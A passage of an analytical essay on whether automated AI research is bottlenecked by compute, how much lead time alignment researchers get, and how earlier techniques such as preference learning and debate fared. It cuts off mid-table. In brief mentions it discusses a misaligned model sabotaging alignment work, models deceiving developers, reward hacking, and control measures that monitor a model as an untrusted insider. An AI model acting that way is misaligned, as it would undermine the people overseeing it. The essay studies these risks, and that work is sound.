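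The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes labor and compute mild complements, although they write that all their checks gave similar results. A σ of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12 and a ceiling of roughly 300-fold. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

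### Reasons to expect a weak bottleneck

Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. He distrusts estimates from other industries partly because they come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, while automated research could raise it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms find new ways to use an input that has become plentiful.

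The first of these is a reason to be unsure about ρ, but not to expect it to be high. The survey is more relevant, but eight guesses are weak evidence for what would happen far beyond the range of human ability.

Davidson also argues that the number of experiments, not the amount of compute, limits progress. Better algorithms let researchers run more experiments of a given quality on the same chips. One reply, suggested by Whitfill and Wu's second model, is that better algorithms also improve the largest models, so the number of experiments near the frontier stays the same. Davidson again answers that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips.

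That history is weaker support than it seems. The number of large tests worldwide may have fallen while each leading company still ran plenty of them. Because the transformer's advantage grows with training compute, measured progress could also have stayed steady even if researchers were finding fewer new methods.

Another argument against a strong bottleneck relies on the formula's symmetry. If unlimited labor can't raise progress above a ceiling, neither can unlimited compute. Since AlexNet, compute for experiments has grown by perhaps eight orders of magnitude and research labor by three or four. With a strongly negative ρ, labor should by now be so scarce relative to compute that more chips are almost worthless, but companies still pay heavily for them. Davidson has accepted this as evidence for a ρ above −0.2 if K means raw compute. The evidence is weaker if K means the number of near-frontier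 experiments, which has changed much less.

His other main reason is that he finds a low ceiling on the speed-up implausible. He thinks unlimited brilliant researchers would probably speed up progress at least tenfold, since they could improve every part of the software, run smaller tests and design each one better. They would also need only one route to better AI that avoids heavy experiments. But someone who expects a strong bottleneck can accept the low ceiling, so he is mostly restating the disagreement.

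Davidson says that the values of ρ in his range make little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. But the table already shows a noticeable difference at 1,000-fold, where the speed-up is 32-fold if ρ is 0 and tenfold if ρ is −0.2. He puts the chance of an extreme acceleration at 10–40%, defining it as software improvements equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute, made within a year and without new hardware.

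### How much computing does good judgment save?

Experiments can measure part of the trade-off directly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested language models on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training text or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run was limited to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100. Twenty-four human experts were recruited to work under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

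The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the human standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could typically reach the same score in less than half the computing time on the same chip. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the human experts, including their pay. GPT-4, from 2023, was only 0.03 times as efficient as the human standard. The efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and about every three months after that.

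In the economists' formula, better judgment of this kind acts like extra compute as well as extra labor. If ρ is −0.2 and automated researchers get 2.3 times as much from each experiment as today's researchers do, the ceiling rises from 32 to about 74. A model that counts only additional researchers leaves out this gain.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking helps the same model. While each experiment ran, they made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It began to predict numerical results, list conditions for stopping a run and search the literature more widely. Its efficiency was 1.38 times that at its normal maximum setting, and the total cost was 53% higher. But the confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

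Accurate predictions could make some experiments unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments from each one's description and the results that preceded it. The best models have closed about half the gap between a crude guess that repeats the previous score and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

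The tasks leave out much of what makes research hard. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, and most runs had a quick and reliable way to score progress. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Models were also worse than the best human experts at judging whether a small improvement was real. Those experts first measured the random variation between runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

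Saving computing time on one chip also doesn't show how well a model would plan thousands of experiments at once. A longer series of tests lets a researcher use each result to choose the next test, while a larger cluster only adds more tests to each round.

Although the models became quicker to match people, their final scores relative to the human standard doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a truly new component. The human experts produced none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be a poor setting for invention.

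### Automated research at OpenAI

OpenAI's records come from real research, but they do not separate the effect of thinking from that of compute. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by the company's research staff. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The company's compute had also grown a lot, so the rise doesn't show that agents made up for a shortage of chips.

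People still supplied much of the judgment. Over the previous six months, someone had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives success rates by task. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. An agent that monitors a run and notices early that it is failing frees the chips for another test.

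These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. They don't show how much faster OpenAI found better algorithms, or how much compute each discovery took. The median researcher's use of agents, at list prices, rose from about $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 in the November figures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. Agents run on chips too, so some of this thinking competes with experiments for hardware.

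OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. In August, new security rules cut the computing assigned to its Astra models by 59% in a week, and its researchers shifted about 85% of the freed computing to work on other models. If they had been short of ideas worth testing, more of it would have gone unused.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong this loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without growth in human labor or compute. They measure AI capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests.

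They start from rough estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year. If that relationship holds, progress will slow unless each tripling of efficiency leads to at least a tripling of research effort. They also estimate that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. So a 7-point gain in capability must triple research effort, or raise it by about 15% a point on a logarithmic scale.

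They estimate the actual effect at about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was still uncertain. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point. At that rate, tripling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.9-fold.

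Nobody measured the 9% directly. Engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and faster engineering does not speed up every part of research, both of which would make the true figure lower. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each new point to be growing. Their threshold concerns only whether an acceleration could start, not how long it would last before the shortage of experiments stopped it.

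The 9% also leaves out the savings that Jaffe and Sherburn measured. In their tests since December 2025, efficiency with compute doubled for every 4.6 points on the index, or about 15% a point. If a fully automated laboratory spent half its budget on experiments and half on running AI researchers, better experiments would contribute half of that 15%, or about 7.5%. To pass the threshold, each point would also have to make the AI researchers about 16% more productive, which is near the bottom of Cunningham's range of 15% to 30%.

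By this calculation, a fully automated laboratory could plausibly keep accelerating without more chips, but the result is fragile. If a third of the budget still went to people, the loop could sustain itself only in the upper half of Cunningham's range, and it could not sustain itself at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. The confidence interval on the doubling also extends to 8.8 points, a value that would cut the 15% to about 8%. The calculation also assumes that savings on one-chip tasks would grow just as fast in the largest laboratories.

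Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. For this to happen in the model, AI must both take over more research tasks and use less compute for each one, and the second requirement is usually harder to meet. "Compute" here means only the chips that run AI researchers, so the model doesn't include any limit on experiments. Adding one would presumably lower the 49%.

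### Old ideas, cheaper tests or larger machines?

Automated researchers would probably begin with old ideas. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, among runs at least half as efficient as the human standard, most submissions combined published methods without changing them much. A researcher that can read the whole literature may find shelved algorithms that hardware can now run, and combinations that nobody has thought to try. These discoveries need little computing beyond a test to confirm them.

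The easiest gains might run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test, built on a public contest, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed.

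Tests that need less compute could extend the search. Barnett found that the compute behind each new innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If automated researchers could keep doubling efficiency every three months on large experiments, it would grow 16-fold a year, and they could more than keep up without new chips. But that is a lot to expect from a trend less than a year old. At the speed Brown and Fogelson assume for an H100, each TasteVal run could use about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This is more than the published experiments behind the transformer used, but less than a thousandth of what Hoffmann's team used to find Chinchilla's scaling law.

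More careful researchers could perhaps have found the Chinchilla rule with small training runs, but the rule saves little compute until runs become very large. Automated researchers could discover such a method on small machines, though a company would still need large ones to get most of the benefit.

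## What does each pattern imply for preparing alignment techniques in advance?

Researchers can align an AI system in advance only if they know something about how it will work. How early they can know that depends on whether its most important algorithm is a shelved algorithm, a product of compute-enabled experimentation or a late idea. Each possibility supports a different argument about when alignment work can start, and each argument has premises that may be false.

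### If the algorithm is already published

If the first dangerous AI system uses a shelved algorithm, alignment researchers could start preparing techniques for it now. To do so, they need the algorithm to be public, they need to be able to identify it, and small versions of it must already show the risky behavior.

Paul Christiano made a similar argument in 2016 about "prosaic" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can and that people could build without new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance that AGI could be built this way above 10%. He argued that the problem of aligning such a system is nearly as tractable before it exists as afterward, because proposals for aligning it depend little on details such as the network's exact design. Having the system to study might make researchers several times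 more efficient, but it would not give them a plan if they had none.

The history of deep learning partly supports the premise that the algorithm is public. Christiano thought that someone in 1990 who was forced to describe a possible AGI could easily have put 10–20% of their probability on the kind of system he had in mind. But only the general approach was public then. Backpropagation was popular, but the transformer didn't appear until 2017, so nobody in 1990 could have prepared an alignment technique that relied on the transformer's details. Companies now also keep some of their methods secret.

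Picking out the right algorithm is harder than it looks in hindsight. Christiano answered that there is a limit to how much this uncertainty can reduce researchers' productivity. Suppose every possible design needs a completely different alignment technique, and the most likely design has probability p. Researchers who work only on that design have a chance p of preparing for the right one, so knowing the right design in advance would make them at most 1/p times as productive. If p is 20%, the limit is fivefold, a gap that extra researchers might make up for. If there are 200 equally likely designs, the limit is 200-fold. The argument therefore works for broad choices, such as whether the system will be a neural network, but not for choosing among many specific designs.

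The premise about small versions has the weakest support. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, gives evidence that abilities usually grow smoothly. In one study they cite, researchers used models with a twentieth of the compute to predict a larger model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point. Individual tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% accuracy in one step. One was GPT-3 on arithmetic word problems, and that step increased compute more than tenfold.

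These studies measure what models can do rather than what they tend to do. If a small model is too weak to deceive its developers, its honesty is little evidence that a larger model will be honest. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) similarly argues that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods, such as having models debate each other, work only with large models.

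### What could a group have achieved in 2010?

A small organization that tried in 2010 to align scaled-up versions of that year's best AI designs would have had trouble choosing one. Support vector machines, plain deep networks and LSTMs had each recently won a contest or set a record. If the organization had chosen support vector machines, it would have spent two years on a method that neural networks would soon beat by a wide margin. Neural networks would have been the right choice, but none at the time could follow a written instruction, so the organization could not have studied how networks misinterpret instructions.

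People who have discussed this thought experiment disagree about whether the group would have helped. Early results might have attracted money and talented researchers, whom the group could have moved to deep learning after 2012. But the group might also have become too attached to its first design and made the whole subject look foolish by 2015.

Its most lasting product might have been data, such as a large collection of human judgments about how an AI system should behave, with a public ranking of methods by how well they predicted those judgments. Such data can remain useful after people replace the algorithms they first used on it. Researchers tested both support vector machines and AlexNet on the same ImageNet photographs, though the two methods had little in common.

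### How much time does an early discovery give?

If a method becomes important only when people can train it with enough compute, we can estimate how long that will take:

years = log(compute when decisive ÷ compute at discovery) ÷ log(yearly growth)

The published experiments behind the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Shah and colleagues describe a possible training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP as 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, which implies that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 500,000 times as much as the transformer experiments. They also cite an estimate that the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. At 4.1-fold growth a year, a 500,000-fold increase would take log(500,000) ÷ log(4.1), or 9.3 years. GPT-4 was released about six years after the transformer paper.

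GPT-3 helps show where the formula went wrong. Training it took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, at six FLOP per parameter per token.

| Period | Growth in compute | Years by the formula | Actual years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer to GPT-3, 2017–20 | 7,900-fold | 6.4 | About 3 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4, 2020–23 | 63-fold | 2.9 | About 3 |
| Both | 500,000-fold | 9.3 | About 6 |

The formula works well after 2020, so the whole error comes from the first three years. The transformer's designers had used one machine for each model, although much more compute was already available. Other researchers could use that compute as soon as they thought a bigger transformer was worth the money. The amount they used grew about 20-fold a year until 2020, and only about fourfold a year after that. For the formula to give six years, it would have to start from about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 100 times what the designers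 used. A better version would therefore start from the largest run that someone could afford at the time of the discovery.

Faster growth in the largest runs may also explain some of the difference. Anthropic estimates that they grew tenfold a year in the mid-2010s. If that rate had continued, the formula would give 5.7 years.

Forecasts also need to account for better methods, which reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that requirement falls threefold each year while the compute used in training runs grows 4.1-fold, a 500,000-fold gap closes in 5.2 years.

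Even the actual six years overstate the lead time, because few people knew in 2017 that the transformer would matter so much. It was plainly a good design, and Forethought reports an extrapolation that it was already about 91 times as efficient as an LSTM at the amount of compute used to introduce it. But it was a translation program, and its test scores did not show that a larger version would write software or answer questions about medicine. Several of Anthropic's future founders worked out scaling laws in 2019, and many others were convinced after GPT-3 in 2020, which left them three or four years before GPT-4. An alignment researcher could have started in 2017, but would have had little reason to choose the transformer over that year's other new designs.

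### If the algorithm comes out of experiments

Compute-enabled experimentation leaves less time to prepare, because researchers find the method when the largest training runs are already close to the size at which it matters. In Barnett's projections, a typical innovation takes 10 to 100 times less compute than the largest runs. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a tenfold gap closes in 1.6 years and a hundredfold gap in 3.3 years.

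The case for optimism is that such methods arrive gradually. If each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last, alignment researchers can find its problems and fix them before the next one. They also need access to these models and enough compute to run their tests.

Google DeepMind's plan relies on the first of these premises. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general abilities will not jump suddenly as compute, data and research effort increase. Their plan can tolerate surprises that are fairly small, rare and limited to narrow skills. It is therefore an "anytime" approach, mainly safety measures that developers could add to current training methods at short notice. It covers abilities that might plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, and leaves the special risks of superintelligence for later, when researchers should know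 more about how such a system would work.

Shah and colleagues base this partly on Grace and others' search through the history of technology. Grace and others found several jumps equal to more than a century of earlier progress on some measure, but these were rare. Shah and colleagues also argue that progress tends to be smooth overall when many people work on different parts of a problem, because one breakthrough leaves the other parts unsolved.

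However, Shah and colleagues assume that progress is continuous relative to research effort, not to time. If automated researchers did a year's work in a month, progress could be smooth in this sense and still leave people only a few weeks to react to each new model. They answer that AI would have to speed up safety research as well. That seems plausible for tasks that safety and capabilities research share, such as writing code for experiments. But this approach requires models that people can trust to help align their successors, and a misaligned model might sabotage the work.

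The plan also assumes that developers will keep using the current paradigm, which Shah and colleagues define as learning and search with ever more compute and data, plus algorithms that use them efficiently. If this approach stops producing progress, they expect the plan to become less useful but also less necessary. If something else replaces it, they say they would have to fundamentally rethink the plan. They consider this unlikely in the near future, since companies have invested heavily in the current approach and no mature rival exists. But the lack of a mature rival is weak evidence that a late idea won't replace it, because such an idea has no track record until someone thinks of it.

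The other premise is that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, which was a major reason for founding Anthropic. The company argued in 2023 that they need this access partly to learn how safety methods change as models grow. It acknowledged a difficult trade-off, because building such models can speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company that sells frontier models. It supports giving safety researchers access to large models more clearly than it supports starting another company to build them.

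### Research that more people cannot speed up

Lead time matters most if some alignment work has to happen in sequence. Nate Soares of MIRI illustrated this with invented numbers in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). In his example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of them into five-year pieces and work on all the pieces at once. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, work that brings it two years closer is disastrous even if it completes all 900 person-years of the divisible research, because the four long projects would then have only 24 of the 25 years they need.

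Soares thinks many people can share most of the work of studying how existing models behave. He thinks finding the right concepts for understanding minds is mostly sequential, because one generation may have to learn a flawed theory before the next can replace it. By his numbers, a project that had to be ready for GPT-4 in 2023 would have started in 1998. That was 19 years before the transformer, so the project could not have relied on the transformer's details.

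The conclusion depends on whether the long projects exist, which some commenters on Soares's essay doubt. One pointed out that engineering often speeds up greatly when a country at war assigns more people to it. The reply was that alignment is not yet a well-defined engineering problem, so a large workforce would not know what to build. Another commenter suggested that rough practical techniques might be enough to align models of about human ability, which could then help align stronger ones. That would remove the need for a complete theory at the start, provided the techniques improve faster than the models.

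*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that before GPT-3, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and achieved little with theory. It cites MIRI's admission of failure and describes Stuart Russell's research on "assistance games", begun in 2016, as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. This could mean that theory needs experiments to guide it, or that the theory is hard and needed more than a few years, as Soares would expect.

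One commenter wanted to lengthen the time between people understanding the basic form of AGI and someone building a superintelligence. Another replied that people will probably build superintelligence before they understand what it consists of. If so, alignment researchers could have a working system and still lack the theory that Soares considers necessary.

### If the idea comes late

For a late idea, the formula for lead time gives a negative number. Suppose a new method needs 3 × 10²³ FLOP when the largest training runs use 10²⁶. At 4.1-fold growth a year, the lead time is −4.1 years, so the largest runs passed the necessary size about four years earlier. The only remaining delay is the time people take to turn the idea into a working system.

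Byrnes expects the most dangerous AI to arrive this way. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core algorithm that people have yet to discover, and points to the human brain as proof that it exists. People invented farming, science and computers with a single basic brain design that has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train an AI system to human level and run it at human speed. A small group might then build a far more powerful kind of AI before anyone else had prepared for it.

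The premise that such an algorithm is waiting is hard to test. Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely appear many years after they first became possible, although he gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. The transformer is also evidence against very long delays, since it appeared at most about five years after it became possible. Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* add that several recent alternatives to the transformer perform about equally well, which may mean that researchers are already close to the limit of what any design can do with the same data and compute. One reply is that these alternatives all use the same general approach, so they may share its limits.

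Another commenter thinks a new approach could come soon because the hardware has only just become cheap. A training run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps roughly the computation in a human lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. More researchers could then afford many experiments at that scale. A discovery made this way would be compute-enabled rather than late, and gradual improvements might give some warning of it.

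The next premise is that the method would quickly become powerful. In his later essay on language models, Byrnes describes two views of how a new kind of machine learning improves. On one view, people soon get close to the best efficiency that the available data and hardware allow. On the other, they need thousands of person-years to find improvements that together make the method many times more efficient. He thinks the small gains in core learning methods since 2018 support the first view, though he calls this weak evidence. His critics reply that although the essentials of a language model might fit in a 30-page guide, developers needed years of research to reach today's systems.

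Byrnes expects development to go faster next time because the new system would need little compute and would not depend on training data for its abilities. Developers could test changes quickly. Critics suggest that people would combine the new method with existing language models, which would make the change more gradual. A system that learns by itself might also learn badly at first, which would give people a chance to notice the danger.

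The final premise is that current alignment techniques would not work on the new system. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses a family tree of AI designs to consider how far back AGI and today's models would share an ancestor. AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning, so techniques that apply to all deep networks might carry over even if techniques for chatbots do not. Byrnes still expects a system further from today's models, and in the later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* he again describes a qualitatively different next generation of AI.

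When the hardware for a method exists before the idea does, alignment researchers could in principle study the method today. But they would first have to discover it, and doing so might start the development they hoped to prepare for.

### Does unused hardware make this worse?

A late idea is more dangerous if its inventors can immediately use a lot of hardware. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures hardware overhang by how much leading companies could quickly increase training compute if they wanted to and had permission. If they could train a model with 100 times more compute tomorrow, the overhang is two orders of magnitude.

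People often use this idea to argue against pausing AI development. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, describes a hypothetical five-year ban during which chips keep improving. When the ban ends, companies can suddenly train much larger models. Heninger looked for similar cases in other technologies and found none. That is some evidence against a sudden jump, but few other technologies depend on a component that improves as fast as chips.

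Estimates of the jump depend heavily on assumptions about chips. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimated that a billion dollars might buy 64 times as much computing after a three-year pause, assuming three new chip generations, each four times better than the last. But computing per dollar has improved by only about 30% a year, or about 2.2-fold over three years. If the computing used in training runs grows 4.1-fold a year, a 64-fold jump would make up almost the whole pause at once, while a 2.2-fold jump would make up about seven months. Companies might catch up further by spending money they had saved or raised during the pause.

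The essay separates two claims that people often confuse. An overhang might make a pause harmful overall, or it might only make the pause less helpful than it first appears. A jump worth seven months after a three-year pause supports the second, weaker claim, because it would still leave most of the extra time for alignment work.

Some people instead conclude that developers should advance quickly so that the best AI always needs most of the available hardware. No single breakthrough could then produce thousands of powerful systems at once. OpenAI's Sam Altman used a version of this argument in 2023. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, objects that he then rushed to build far more computing hardware, which would enlarge the stock the argument was meant to keep small.

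Finishing a training run also frees hardware, according to the same page. Running a finished model takes about a third as much computing per token as training it. If a company trained a model on 1.4 trillion tokens in three months, the same chips could in principle process 4.2 trillion tokens with it in the next three months. The actual number would be lower because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training on it. Developers cannot remove this kind of overhang by moving faster, because every large training run creates it.

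Limiting algorithms while hardware grows may not work either. Forethought discusses a proposal called AI 2040, in which training runs would grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while algorithmic progress slowed. Researchers would probably still find methods whose advantages grow with scale. Alignment researchers could gain time under such a policy, then face several important new methods in quick succession.

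### What should researchers prepare?

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to harm. For alignment research, whether it is better to act early or wait depends on where the important algorithm is likely to come from.

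| Source of the algorithm | Time that hardware allows | Preparation it favors | Main way to waste the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelved algorithm | About six years for the transformer, but about three after GPT-3 showed its importance | Techniques tied to that algorithm | Choosing the wrong algorithm |
| Compute-enabled experimentation | Roughly 1.6 to 3.3 years | Compute and access to new models for safety researchers | Running tests too slowly to affect the next model |
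| Late idea | None | General methods that work with many algorithms | Making them too general to work well on any real system |

General methods are the best protection against choosing the wrong algorithm, but some depend on other assumptions. Google DeepMind's plan includes a second line of defense that treats a model as an untrusted insider, monitors what it does and restricts what it can reach. These measures could also apply to a new kind of AI if it ran inside an organization that used them, but not to a system that someone trained at home on one graphics card.

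Reserved compute can also be less useful than it sounds. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.1-fold a year, safety researchers who can use only one-hundredth as many FLOP are 3.3 years behind, and those who can use one-tenth are 1.6 years behind. A 3.3-year lag could use up the entire lead time for a method that researchers found at one-hundredth of full scale. Many alignment tests need far less compute because they start from a finished model. For those tests, early access to the newest model may be more useful than a large supply of chips.

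Christiano's 2016 essay gives a reason to put more effort into alignment techniques for known algorithms than the odds of those algorithms leading to advanced AI would suggest. He guessed that an hour of alignment work might matter ten times more if advanced AI arrived within 15 years, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. An early arrival is also more likely if existing methods are enough. If advanced AI were equally likely to come early from known methods or later from a new one, then by his guess preparing for known methods would deserve about ten times the weight, unless preparing for a new method takes so long that it has to start now.

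## Which alignment techniques were ready before the models that needed them?

Some of the models that early alignment researchers were preparing for now exist, so we can apply the three-date test to their techniques. Alignment techniques often take little compute, but nobody can tell whether they work until models are capable enough. We therefore change the second date in the table to the year when such models appeared.

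| Technique | Proposed | Models good enough to test it | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | 2011–12; with deep networks, 2017 | 2017 for games, 2019–20 for language | Worked on GPT-3 in 2022, after several changes |
| Debate between AI systems | 2018 | About 2023 | Mixed results; a clear gain from training in 2026 |
| Sparse dictionary learning | 1996, in neuroscience | About 2019 | Readable features in 2023; its purpose in dispute since 2026 |
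| Constitutional AI | 2022 | 2022 | Worked within the same project |
| Inoculation prompting | 2025 | About 2025 | Worked within the same project |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 2000; for alignment, 2016 | 2016 for robots | Little used on language models |

### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning needs a score, but nobody can write a formula that scores most of what people want from an AI system. Preference learning gets the score from people's choices. A person compares two examples of the system's behavior and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The system then learns to do what the reward model scores highly.

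Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds. If the reward model gives the clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 3 points means a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made.

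The team tried this on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and hid the real score from the system. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real score. The games were harder, and even with 5,500 human comparisons, the system never got past the first level of Qbert. But a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

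Other researchers had trained systems on human rankings since about 2011, but on much simpler problems. Harder problems probably required deep reinforcement learning, which didn't produce an Atari player until 2013. Hardware prices don't explain the delay. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of one Atari run at about $25 for computing and $36 for labor. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, the computing for the same run would have cost about $90 in 2012.

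Language brought new problems. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. A language model can earn a high score by drifting into strange text that the reward model misjudges, so they subtracted a penalty:

reward = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability the model in training gives a text, and ρ is the probability the original model gave it. If training makes a text 100 times more likely, the penalty is 4.6β.

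About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make the model continue stories in a happier or more descriptive style. Summarization went less well, because after 60,000 comparisons the model had mostly learned to copy, and 98% of the sentences in its news summaries came straight from the article. In 84% of cases, the paid labelers still preferred its summaries to ones written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers looked for copied sentences because that was a quick way to check accuracy. The robot experiments had not raised this problem, since anyone can see whether a robot has landed a backflip.

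Some early lessons also applied only partly to language tasks. In the Atari game Pong, a system whose reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start sometimes rallied endlessly without trying to score. This suggested that people should keep giving feedback throughout training. For writing style, one batch of feedback at the start worked just as well. Constant feedback seemed to help with summaries, but it made the software fragile and bad labelers hard to identify, so the team planned to collect feedback in batches.

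*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) brought the method to a commercial model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the outputs of versions of GPT-3. People preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks that required using only a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% as much compute as training GPT-3.

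The larger model again brought a new difficulty, because preference training made it worse at some standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this decline an alignment tax, and they removed most of it by mixing ordinary text into the training. The model still followed harmful instructions, and when asked for toxic text, it wrote more of it than GPT-3 did.

Preference learning is the best example of successful preparation. It existed three years before GPT-3, but InstructGPT came about two years after GPT-3's release, so starting early on the idea was not enough to have the technique finished when the model was released.

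### Debate

Preference learning rewards only what people can judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to extend it to questions too hard for the judge. Two AI systems give answers, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which one gave the most true, useful information. Each system is trained to win. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

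Counting primes shows why this might be so. Suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. Bob objects, and Alice must give a count for each half of the range. Because her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and Bob picks that half. After about 20 rounds of halving, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

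Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge who can only check short steps could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They did not expect real systems to come close to this, and they worried that people might believe whichever debater already agreed with them.

The only experiment with AI debaters in "AI Safety via Debate" used handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. The judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. With six pixels from the debate, it was right 88.9% of the time if the lying program had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it didn't. The team wanted debates in ordinary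 language, but wrote that dialogue programs were still far from human level and suggested using people as debaters in the meantime.

The later tests of debate, reviewed in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), did not favor it at first. In 2022, short debates between people did not significantly help readers answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, longer debates between skilled people did help, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. A 2024 study found gains when the debaters could see information hidden from the judge, and another that year found mixed results when the debaters had no such information.

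Most of these studies used models that were already trained and had them argue. Irving had proposed training models through argument, and Kenton's team at Google DeepMind did so. A single model played two roles, writing solutions to competition mathematics problems and criticizing them. A weaker model judged whether each final answer was right, and the two roles split the reward according to its votes. The experimenters knew the correct answers but did not use them in this training.

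| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
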